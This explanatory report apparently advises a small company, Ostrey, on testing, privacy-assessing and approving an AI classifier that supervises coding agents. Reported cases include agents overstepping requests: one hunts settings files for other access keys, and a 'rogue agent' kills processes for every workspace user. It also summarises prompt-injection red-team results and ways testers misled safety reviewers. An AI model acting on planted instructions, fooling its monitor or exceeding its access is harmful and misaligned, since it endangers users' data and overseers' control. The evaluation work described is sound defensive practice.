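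Even an adaptive test can mislead if the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist planted instructions, tried an automated attack that learns from its successes. The attack received no signal it could learn from, and the paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. A report of finding no successful attacks therefore needs to state who looked, for how long, and with what help.

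### What to commission

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI wrote the guidance for safeguards that stop users from misusing a model, but the steps work equally well for an action classifier.

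AISI recommends naming the attackers under consideration and any assumptions about them. Security engineers call this a *threat model*. Ostrey's might state that an outsider who can place text in a web page, a bug report or a software package must not be able to make an agent send out customer data or delete production records. It should also list what the test leaves out, such as an employee who misuses an administrator's password. Perplexity, for example, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Guided by a threat model, the testers showed that an attacker could extract private information from a user's Gmail account (*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, 2026). According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AI companies and their evaluators usually don't publish substantive threat models, so it is hard for a buyer to tell what kind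 of attacker a vendor's test represents.

Ostrey must then decide what the testers may see. Real attackers may spend far longer than any contract pays for. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), compensates by giving testers advantages such as full knowledge of the defences or a version with looser thresholds. Ostrey can share its policy, permission rules and network settings, but only the vendor can give access to the rest of the classifier. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside evaluators get "black-box" access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but see nothing in between. If Ostrey's testers have only this access, their failure to break in is weaker evidence that the classifier is secure.

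The testers also need written permission from both Ostrey and the vendor. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The vendor's automated systems could easily misidentify a paid tester as a criminal and close Ostrey's account.

The testing budget is better set in hours than in number of attacks. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests, and a separate team tries to get them past the safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester of hours spent against requests fulfilled. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains how a company can use such results to estimate risk and set a threshold for that estimate.

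Ostrey might buy 240 hours of testing, with 160 for the first round and 80 for a retest, and require that no tester gets a serious action past the classifier during the retest. A pass would show only that such testers need more than 80 hours to do so. That may be enough for a classifier that only Ostrey uses. But an attacker who breaks a widely sold product can reuse the attack on many companies, so spending a thousand hours on it could be worthwhile.

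The testers should divide their attacks into two sets before any repairs begin. The classifier's builders see the first set and get a fixed period, perhaps four weeks, to respond. The testers then use the second set, along with new attacks designed against the repaired version. They also rerun attacks the classifier used to catch and a sample of legitimate actions, because a repair can make the classifier miss more attacks or block more legitimate actions.

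*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar sequence, in which the company can dispute a finding but unresolved disputes stay in the record. It also recommends letting evaluators conclude that the evidence is insufficient. Without that option, a company could improve its result by withholding access.

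The contract should include the right to publish from the start, since a company that has just failed a test is unlikely to grant it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the company remove narrowly defined sensitive information, while the evaluator controls everything else and states whether the cuts affect the conclusions. Ostrey could withhold working attacks until the vendor has fixed the problem, and still publish which version was tested, how many hours were spent and how many attacks succeeded.

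### Apollo Research's pilot on auto mode

Anthropic and Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran such a cycle of attack, repair and retest on auto mode in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, covering broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the campaign also used fixed test sets, such as MonitoringBench, and dynamic tests.

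Apollo shared a set of successful attacks and its recommendations. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, including whether a code repository is public and where different kinds of data may go. Apollo retested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

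The pilot's most useful finding is that the improvement can't have come solely from Anthropic patching the examples it was given, because the retest included unseen attacks. The size of the improvement is less certain. At the original 12% miss rate, the classifier would miss 120 of 1,000 attacks and catch 880. After the repair, it would catch 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 of the 880 it used to catch, leaving 78 misses, or nearly 8%. The published 7% may be lower because it includes the shared attacks, which Anthropic could tune against. Anthropic doesn't give the miss rate on the unseen attacks alone, or the number of attacks.

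In this example, the repaired classifier misses roughly three attacks it used to block for every ten it newly blocks. Ostrey would want to know which three, because a repair that stopped ten minor attacks but let through three database deletions would do more harm than good.

Both companies' accounts also omit the false-block rates before and after the repair, so the gain may have come partly from blocking more legitimate work. Neither account mentions new attacks designed to defeat the repaired version. Anthropic points out that the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in daily use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

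Apollo's account raises the design question of whether to block a risky change when the agent writes it or only when something runs or publishes it. A miss rate can't settle this. Blocking early stops more harmless work, while waiting leaves fewer chances to intervene. Ostrey's testers need to know which option the company has chosen, or they may record a miss where it intended a later check to catch the change.

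### Trajectory Labs' comparison with Codex

Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test complete products, including the agent, its model and its safeguards. The test used 72 scenarios in which an agent encountered planted instructions while working. In real use, a successful attack would have caused harm such as leaked data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July 2026.

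| Product and setting | Successful attacks | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Recent Claude models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160, if the average covers the same three models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

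No attack succeeded in 720 runs, which puts the upper limit on the true success rate somewhere between about 0.4% and 4%. The 3/*n* rule gives 0.4% if all 720 runs are independent, but they are 72 scenarios run ten times each. If the repeats added nothing, there would be only 72 cases and the limit would be about 4%, but they do add a little. The limit applies only to attacks like these 72. On 27 August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he claimed worked 80% of the time.

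We also learn almost nothing about auto mode's classifier from the result of 0 successful attacks in 720 runs, because the models' own resistance mostly explains that result. With permission checks off, the Claude models resisted all but about one attack in a thousand. At that rate, even if the classifier had allowed everything, there would have been about an even chance of no successful attacks in 720 runs with one model. Apollo's pilot is better evidence on the classifier because it inserted the harmful actions directly, as if the agent had already gone wrong.

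The comparison shows more about OpenAI's safeguards than about Anthropic's. Auto-review mode cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%, from 137 to 42. Some of that reduction may come from the sandbox, which full-access mode removes, and some of the 42 successful attacks may never have reached the reviewer.

Anthropic sells one of the two products, paid for the comparison and announced the results itself. Some design choices favoured Codex, or at least didn't favour Claude. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at "high". Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to the models under test. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on its successors than on a rival's model, or Anthropic might already have trained the successors to resist that style of attack. The published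 figures don't show which is the case.

Both products also used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built and that lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks, so its result might be better in a normal installation. By the time Anthropic published the figures on 7 August, OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review that could change them.

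OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly. Its own results date from April, before the comparison, and measure something else. Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer artificial cases in which planted instructions had already led to a dangerous request. It denied 99.3% of the requests to run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload data, and 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block, but a company concerned about deleted records may disagree. On the hard version of MonitoringBench, the reviewer denied at least one action in 96.1% of the harmful sessions.

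OpenAI's testers found cases where they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands that the user had not approved, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security. The 99.3% result on a company's own artificial cases and the 5.83% success rate in a rival's test are compatible because the first measures the reviewer alone and the second measures the whole product.

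### Testing with the safeguard on and off

Testers can measure a safeguard's contribution by switching it on and off, if the unprotected agent fails often enough to leave room for improvement. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* with six coding products, including Claude Code and Codex. All six ran the same model, GLM-5.2, on programming tasks with malicious material planted in the agent's environment. Separate automatic checks recorded whether the attack worked and whether the agent finished its real task.

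| Change | Successful attacks | Effect on real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping confirmations | Rose from 29.2% to 95.6% | More completed |
| Isolating the agent from the network | Fell from 57.1% to 0.8% | 24.5 percentage points fewer completed |
| Making the agent read-only | Fell from 8.3% to 0.8% | 34.0 percentage points fewer completed |

Skipping confirmations here means running without approval prompts, not having a classifier decide them, so the first row doesn't measure auto mode or Auto-review. The starting rates also differ too much to rank the safeguards fairly. The design is still the right one for Ostrey to copy. Ostrey would run the same attacks with the classifier on and off, and count finished tasks as well as successful attacks. If its agent's model resists nearly all the attacks without the classifier, Ostrey can use a weaker model for this test or insert the harmful actions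 directly, as Apollo did.

### In-house, hired and independent testers

| Tester | Access | Independence | Cost to Ostrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrey's own staff | Full for Ostrey's systems, usually black-box for the vendor's classifier | Low | Staff time |
| A hired firm | Whatever the contract and the vendor allow | Depends on who chooses, pays and may publish | Fees and staff time |
| A government institute | Sometimes early or privileged access to a developer's models | High | Nothing, but Ostrey can't order a test |
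| Academic researchers | Usually the public product | High, though they may fear losing access | Nothing, but they won't test Ostrey's configuration |

Ostrey should have its own staff attack the classifier first, because paying outsiders to find an obvious gap in the permission rules wastes money. These staff shouldn't be the people who configured it. Google DeepMind separates the two teams to reduce shared blind spots, and a company with only 40 engineers can at least borrow someone from another project.

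Hiring a firm doesn't by itself make a test independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes many supposedly external assessments as hybrids, in which the developer chooses and pays the assessor, sets the scope and may be able to veto bad results. If Ostrey hires the firm to test Anthropic's classifier, the firm at least doesn't depend on Anthropic for its fee. But Ostrey's managers may want the classifier to pass so that they can switch it on, and they shouldn't be able to end the firm's contract.

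Kalkar and colleagues would go further and use a common fund to separate payment from evaluation. They would also bar evaluators from selling repairs or advice to the companies they assess, and exclude shareholders in the company under test. Such rules are hard to apply in a small field. Apollo, for example, sells Watcher, a product for overseeing agents, and recommended repairs to Anthropic as part of the pilot. That doesn't discredit its findings, but a buyer should ask every testing firm what else it sells.

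Giving outside evaluators deeper access can be worth the staff time it takes on both sides and the greater risk of exposing trade secrets. In March 2026, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Evaluators can still have too little access when they work on site. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI, they couldn't query the model involved, and the visit grew from two days to six. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that outside evaluators generally get too little access, information and time.

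Government institutes have advantages that Ostrey couldn't buy. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions expertise in national security and repeated tests that track safeguards over time. But the institutes work mainly with the largest developers, and their results may not help a customer much. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that AISI would keep its methods confidential, publish only selected results, and not certify any system as safe.

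Ostrey will probably hire testers for a small test of its own configuration and combine the results with any outside evidence on the vendor's product. It should check which version that evidence covers, because *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. For example, Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code in July, and by the autumn researchers were testing version 2.1.288.

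## Privacy and fair treatment of the people it watches

To judge whether an agent had permission, Ostrey's classifier would read 40 engineers' work messages all day, along with any customer details in their agents' commands. We assume the engineers work in the EU, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies.

### What the classifier reads, and who receives it

| Data | Example at Ostrey | Whom it concerns |
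|---|---|---|
| User's messages | "Maria is off sick, rerun her delivery job" | The engineer and a colleague |
| Commands | An upload that includes a delivery address | A customer |
| File names | A dismissal letter with someone's initials in its name | An employee |
| Credentials | A password inside a web address | Everyone whose records it unlocks |
| Verdicts and explanations | "Blocked: the user did not authorise this deletion" | The engineer |
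| Review notes | A colleague's view on whether the engineer had permission | The engineer and the reviewer |

The message about Maria contains health information, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most personal data. Engineers will type such remarks without thinking about the classifier. The classifier's explanation adds new information about the engineer, and a manager who doesn't know the system could easily read it as an accusation.

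Blocking a leak can create another copy of the secret. If an agent tries to send a password to an outside website and the classifier blocks the command, the classifier has still received the password, and its log may keep it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access keys. If a classifier blocks a search like that, a reviewer looking into the block may see the keys too.

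With a vendor's product, much of this data leaves the company anyway, because the agent's model usually runs on the vendor's or a cloud provider's servers. Even the tool results that auto mode does not pass to its classifier, such as the contents of a customer file, leave Ostrey, because the probe that scans them for planted instructions runs on a server. If Ostrey bought its classifier from a second vendor, another company would receive the data.

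In its guidance *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data-protection regulator, the AEPD, expects a company to document these flows and establish each recipient's legal role. A vendor that handles personal data only on Ostrey's behalf is a *processor* and needs a contract that meets Article 28 of the GDPR. Ostrey must also check whether the vendor reuses the data, for example to train models, and whether the data leaves the EU, which requires further legal safeguards.

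Some vendors can check for misuse without keeping the content. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which the cloud data company Snowflake helped design, runs automated safety reviews without retaining customers' content or letting outsiders read it. Ostrey should ask any vendor how long it keeps the classifier's inputs and whether its staff can read them.

### Giving the classifier context without personal data

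Giving a detector information about what people are permitted to do can prevent unfair accusations. Snowflake built a detector that reads an agent's whole sequence of actions, and tried it for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job is to attack the company's own systems. At first it flagged potentially risky activity by every one of these staff members. Once it took account of what they had permission to test, it raised no alerts. Snowflake doesn't report whether the added context also hid cases where staff exceeded their permission, which is a danger when a model is told that someone is allowed to attack systems.

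But the GDPR allows a company to process only the personal data it needs. In a January 2026 report on agents, the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, listed excessive use of personal information and overly broad purposes among the new risks. Giving a classifier less data can also make it more accurate. Anthropic's classifier did worse with extra context, and Anthropic suggests this is because a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to frame its actions favourably.

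Ostrey can avoid much of the conflict by working out exactly which fact the classifier needs. AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. A company could download the whole list, or it could ask the organiser about that one person. Ostrey's permission system could likewise report whether this user may delete test data today, without sending the classifier a name, job title or team rota. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO has suggested registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. Such a register could supply the answer. Some useful context, such as whether a code repository is public, does not concern any person.

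Redaction removes much of the sensitive data that remains. Before the text reaches the classifier, software replaces each name, address and password with a label, such as "customer address 1". The classifier can still detect that the agent is sending a customer's address to an outside site. Snowflake uses labels that last for one session and stores the real identities separately for authorised reviewers. If a final scan finds sensitive data that the redaction missed, the whole session fails and none of it goes to the model. In a classifier that decides before an action runs, that failure would count as an unusable verdict towards Ostrey's 0.1% limit.

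Redaction can also remove evidence the classifier needs. If a colleague's email address and a competitor's both become "email address 1", the classifier can't distinguish a routine message from a leak. The labels should show whether an address is inside or outside the company, and Ostrey should run its tests with redaction switched on. If a vendor's built-in classifier has no place to add redaction, Ostrey can at least keep passwords and customer records out of folders that agents can read.

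### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake also reviewed 610 internal sessions that its detector had flagged. The reviewers looked at the original requests, the agents' actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcomes.

| Finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

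Even if all 28 unresolved cases proved real, only 8% of the flags would have been correct. Most flagged sessions were legitimate work, such as checking permissions or troubleshooting, that resembled an attack. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing the context.

A confirmed detection doesn't mean an employee did anything wrong. Snowflake designed this detector to find misuse by users, yet the 21 confirmed cases also included agents that had apparently gone beyond the request. The company doesn't say how many were of each kind. In a separate trial on about 12,000 sequences of actions by engineering staff's agents, the detector flagged three people. Two were doing ordinary development work that looked like scanning a network. The third case was real, but Snowflake attributes it to a rogue agent that had ended a process for every user of a cloud workspace.

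The review doesn't measure misses, because all 610 sessions were ones the detector had flagged. Snowflake also cautions that the figures don't measure accuracy in live use.

Ostrey therefore must not treat a flag as proof against an employee. The classifier makes about 400 false blocks a month, an average of 10 per engineer. If a manager investigated every engineer with three or more blocks in a month, nearly all of them would qualify without having done anything wrong. An investigator has to establish from other evidence what the engineer asked for, whether they had permission, and whether the agent chose the harmful step itself.

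### When a block becomes a decision about a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, explains that to count as significant, the effect must be able to change a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices significantly, affect them for a long time, or in extreme cases exclude or discriminate against them. Blocking a command is an automated decision, but it rarely has such an effect, since an engineer whose agent can't delete a code branch, for example, loses a few minutes.

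| Situation | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| The classifier blocks the deletion of a code branch | No, only a software action stops |
| It blocks a customer's refund and nobody reviews the case | Possibly, depending on the sum and the customer's situation |
| Three blocks automatically suspend an engineer without pay | Very probably |
| A manager dismisses an engineer after reading only the flag | Possibly, because the manager's involvement may be a formality |

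In a similar 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated score can itself count as the decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. So having a manager sign the letter may not be enough to avoid Article 22.

The classifier can also affect people when it allows an action. If an agent decides to close a customer's credit account and the classifier allows it, no person has taken part in the decision. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the customer must also be able to get a person involved, give their side and contest the decision.

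In the UK, a 2025 Act replaced the general prohibition with a right to challenge decisions, backed by safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* reports that the ICO's draft defines a decision broadly enough to include a blocked command. But the effect on the person must still be significant, so an ordinary block would probably fall outside the stricter rules there too.

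### Ostrey's impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data-protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. AEPD says using an agent doesn't always trigger this duty. Ostrey's classifier very probably does, because EU regulators' guidelines list systematic monitoring and data about employees, who can't easily refuse, as signs of high risk, and two signs are usually enough to require an assessment. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that EU governments want a common list of high-risk uses and standard templates. Negotiations with the European Parliament had not begun by late November, so Ostrey must follow the present rules.

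Ostrey writes that the classifier exists to stop agents from taking actions its policy defines as dangerous, and that the logs exist to find and correct the classifier's mistakes. "Improving security" would be too broad a purpose because it could justify almost any use of the logs. The legal basis is Ostrey's legitimate interest in protecting its systems, which AEPD accepts for cybersecurity if the processing is necessary and proportionate. Consent would be a weak basis because an engineer can't freely refuse an employer.

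Ostrey first asks whether the classifier is necessary and what other controls could achieve without reading anyone's messages. Taking away an agent's delete rights and blocking unapproved destinations need no personal data. The classifier is necessary only where permission depends on what the user asked for. Permission prompts would involve less monitoring, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands when prompted to approve them.

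**Risks.** AEPD distinguishes a risk, which may or may not materialise, from an impact that is certain. Reading the engineers' messages is a certain impact, so Ostrey has to justify it however well it protects the logs. The main risks are these:

| Risk | People affected | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A manager treats a block as misconduct | Engineers | Managers can't open the logs |
| A log exposes health details or private remarks | Engineers and colleagues | Redaction and early deletion |
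| A log exposes passwords or addresses | Customers and staff | Redaction and restricted access |
| The vendor keeps or reuses the data | Engineers and customers | Contract terms and limits on retention |
| Some jobs attract far more false blocks | Security and operations staff | Monthly comparison of job roles |
| The classifier misses a leak | Customers | Network rules and the tests already described |

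### Access, retention and disciplinary use

AEPD recommends collecting only what security and traceability require, replacing users' identities with codes, and setting a separate deletion period for each kind of data. The GDPR doesn't specify any periods for these logs. Ostrey might choose the following:

| Record | Who can open it | Deleted after |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted messages and commands | Two named security reviewers | 30 days |
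| Verdicts without any text | The team that monitors the classifier | 12 months |
| Review notes | Reviewers, and the engineer on request | 12 months after the case closes |
| Key linking codes to names | A reviewer, with a second person's approval | 30 days, or when an open case closes |

Thirty days leaves time to sample the logs for missed actions. A longer period would need a reason more specific than possible usefulness.

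The assessment should bar using these records to measure working hours, speed or performance. Such use could also make the classifier high-risk under the AI Act. An exception for suspected sabotage is reasonable, as AEPD recognises that records can help prevent abuse by employees. Someone outside the engineer's management line should open any such case, and the engineer should see the evidence and be able to respond before anyone reaches a conclusion.

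Before the classifier starts, Ostrey must tell the engineers what it reads, who receives the data and how long records are kept. Customers also need to know if their details go to another company's AI service. The ICO has questioned whether one general explanation at the start is enough for an agent whose data sources change from run to run. Ostrey can add a short message to each block, with the reason and a link to contest the decision. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) expects new ICO guidance in spring 2027, so a company with UK staff should revisit its notices then.

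### Contesting a block

An engineer who contests a block needs an answer while the work still matters. Ostrey could promise an answer within an hour during an outage or a security incident, and within a working day otherwise. If engineers contested one block in 20, the reviewers would receive about 24 cases a month.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, as summarised in Knights' *What new ICO and CMA guidance means*, a reviewer of automated decisions should have suitable training and the authority to change the outcome. The law doesn't require this for an ordinary block, but a reviewer without that authority couldn't help the engineer. The AEPD adds that reviewers need enough time and information, and freedom from pressure. These conditions are easy to neglect, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

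At Ostrey, the reviewer would see the request, the command and the classifier's reason, and could approve the action, refuse it or ask for more information. Snowflake requires its reviewers to give a written reason for every finding and doesn't let them overwrite earlier entries. Ostrey can do the same, adding a correction when a block turns out to be wrong. It must also be able to find an engineer's messages if the engineer makes a GDPR access request.

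Customers need a separate way to get a block reviewed, because someone whose refund never arrives won't know that a classifier stopped it. Ostrey's customer service staff must be able to see that a block caused the delay and send the case to a reviewer.

### Comparing groups and job roles

An acceptable average can hide a classifier that makes one team's work very difficult. Suppose Ostrey divides its monthly false blocks by job role:

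| Group | Legitimate actions | False blocks | Rate | False blocks per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 security engineers | 9,900 | 120 | 1.2% | 30 |
| 36 other engineers | 90,000 | 280 | 0.3% | About 8 |
| All 40 | 99,900 | 400 | 0.4% | 10 |

The overall rate is well within Ostrey's limit of 0.8%, but the rate for security engineers exceeds it. These engineers face more than one false block each working day, probably because their legitimate work looks like an attack, as it did at Snowflake. Exempting the whole team would be dangerous, since anyone who hijacked one of their agents would gain the same exemption. Ostrey can instead give the classifier the systems and dates that each approved security test covers.

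The classifier may also treat people differently if it misinterprets requests written in a second language or in very short phrases. To check this, Ostrey can write the same request in several languages and styles, attach the same command to each, and see whether the verdict changes. This test doesn't require collecting data on nationality or ethnic origin.

Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* says the ICO expects employers who automate hiring to review it for bias every month. A blocked command matters much less than a rejected job application, but comparing the verdicts every month would take Ostrey little work because it already records them.

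### Consultation and the decision

Ostrey must ask its data protection officer, if it has one, for advice and, where appropriate, ask the engineers or their representatives for their views. National employment law may require more. In Germany, for example, a works council generally has a say over technology that can monitor employees. Ostrey should consult these people while it can still change the design. If the engineers object that reviewers could read private remarks, Ostrey could shorten the 30 days or show reviewers only the part of the session that led to the block.

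If the engineers accepted the plan after Ostrey agreed to show reviewers less, the company could let the classifier supervise programming agents under these conditions. Ostrey would keep agents out of payroll and personnel folders, where the messages would be far more sensitive. An agent that handles refunds would need its own assessment because of Article 22. If a high risk remained despite the safeguards, Article 36 would require Ostrey to consult the regulator before starting.

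The decision covers only the data flows that Ostrey assessed. If the vendor gave the classifier a new input, as Anthropic did when it added the project's instruction file, Ostrey would have to check what personal data that input contains and update the assessment.

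## Who approves deployment, and on what evidence

Ostrey now has pass marks, test results, a report from its hired attackers and a privacy assessment, and somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to deploy the classifier. The project's owner, the head of platform engineering, knows it best, but she has worked on it for months and promised her colleagues fewer permission prompts. She could read a borderline result generously without being dishonest, so somebody else should make the final decision.

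### Roles and vetoes

| Role | At Ostrey | Task | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of platform engineering | Proposes which actions the classifier may decide and assembles the evidence | Proposes only |
| Builders | Three platform engineers | Configure the classifier and answer questions about it | None |
| Validator | A data analyst from delivery planning | Repeats part of the testing and checks the labels and intervals | Veto if the classifier fails a pass mark |
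| Security reviewer | Head of security | Checks the permissions and what a missed action could reach | Veto if a miss could damage anything outside the proposed scope |
| Privacy reviewer | Data protection officer | Reviews the impact assessment | Can delay the decision until the assessment is complete, then advises |
| Executive | Chief operating officer | Accepts the residual risk (the harm that remains possible after all safeguards) or refuses | Final decision, but cannot override a veto |

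The validator can veto deployment only on the factual question of whether the classifier reached the marks the directors set. How much harm Ostrey should tolerate is a business question, over which the validator has no special authority. The executive can refuse approval even if everyone else is satisfied.

The data protection officer mainly advises, because the GDPR gives the officer the job of monitoring how the company handles data. An officer who had approved the classifier would later be checking their own decision. If the executive rejects the officer's advice, they should record why. The executive can accept the risk of Ostrey losing time and money, but can't waive the legal rights of its engineers and customers.

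A reviewer who vetoes deployment should state which requirement the classifier failed and what evidence would change the decision. The owner can then fix the problem and retest on new cases, request a more limited deployment, or appeal to the directors. The directors may raise their limit from one serious incident a year to two if they sign the decision, but they can't declare that a failed test passed. The existing safeguards stay in place until the dispute is over.

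A reviewer with a veto can also stop a project by not responding. Ostrey could give each reviewer ten working days to decide, after which the executive appoints a substitute for anyone who hasn't. It should never treat a reviewer's silence as approval.

### Approval by the developer's own safety staff

AI developers mostly approve their own safeguards. A serious argument for this is that their staff can read the classifier's full instructions, test it on real work that outsiders may never see, and fix it within days. The product also changes so often that an outside approval could be out of date by the time it arrives.

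OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the final decision to one person. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a course of action, then the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to deploy and accepts the residual risk. This makes clear who is responsible, but the same leaders appoint the group's members and can decide without it, so the group has no veto. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

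Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly approve a regular report on the risks of the company's models, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both must give explicit approval if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk already posed by other companies' models. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. A complaint about the officer can go to a board member.

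OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic's covers catastrophic risks such as the destabilisation of global systems. Neither governs the release of an ordinary product classifier, where the harm at stake is far smaller, such as a haulage company losing its delivery records.

A classifier may still appear in these processes as a safeguard for a powerful model. OpenAI lists an AI monitor that supervises an agent's actions as one example of protection against a misaligned model, and suggests testing the monitor with an agent deliberately trained or directed to misbehave. But deciding that a model is safe enough with its monitor in place doesn't show that the monitor can protect a customer's database. Ostrey should ask its vendor who approved the classifier for general use, and what miss rate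 would have led that person to refuse.

OpenAI is also changing its process. In August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review those decisions, which is weaker than a requirement.

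The main objection is that the company is judging itself. In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the scaling policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be right, and the company deserves credit for publishing the lapses, but it set the original deadline, missed it, judged the consequences and set the new deadline itself.

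The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the current version of the policy depends on trust, because Anthropic can change its contents at any time. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the attorney general alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Whether or not the allegation is true, an in-house approver would find it hardest to refuse deployment in a culture like that.

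### Validators inside the organisation

Banks have long had one group of employees build a model and another look for its faults. The best-known American statement of this approach is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. Its central idea is *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get the model changed. These reviewers should have no responsibility for building or using the model, and no stake in whether it passes. They also need enough skill to find the faults and enough influence to get managers to act on them.

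Supporters of internal validation can argue that it has many of the strengths of the developer's position without its main weakness. A validator at Ostrey can see the company's real commands, permission rules and incident history. No vendor's safety team has all of that, and an outside auditor would need weeks to learn it. The validator also stays at the company after the approval and has to work with the people a bad decision would harm.

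SR 11-7 applies the same standards to models a bank buys. The bank should ask the vendor for evidence of how it built and tested the product, check the results against the bank's own data, and plan for the product becoming unavailable. These steps suit an action classifier well.

The letter has limits as an authority, though. It defines a model as something that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and a bank could dispute whether "allow" and "block" are quantitative estimates. The 2011 text also doesn't mention generative AI. Before relying on it, a bank needs to ask its supervisor whether newer guidance has replaced it and whether that guidance covers generative AI. Ostrey isn't a bank, so it can borrow the idea without settling these questions.

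Internal validators also have the same chief executive as the people they check. The analyst from delivery planning may want a transfer to platform engineering next year. Ostrey can reduce the pressure on her by having her report on this work to the directors and by keeping the owner out of her performance review. With only 40 engineers, Ostrey may have nobody else with the right skills. If so, it could pay an outside statistician for a few days, which would cost far less than a full audit.

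### Outside auditors and governments

Anthropic, itself a developer, writes that its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. Companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and only an outsider can hold them all to the same standard. A bad decision would also mostly harm people outside the company, who have no say in it.

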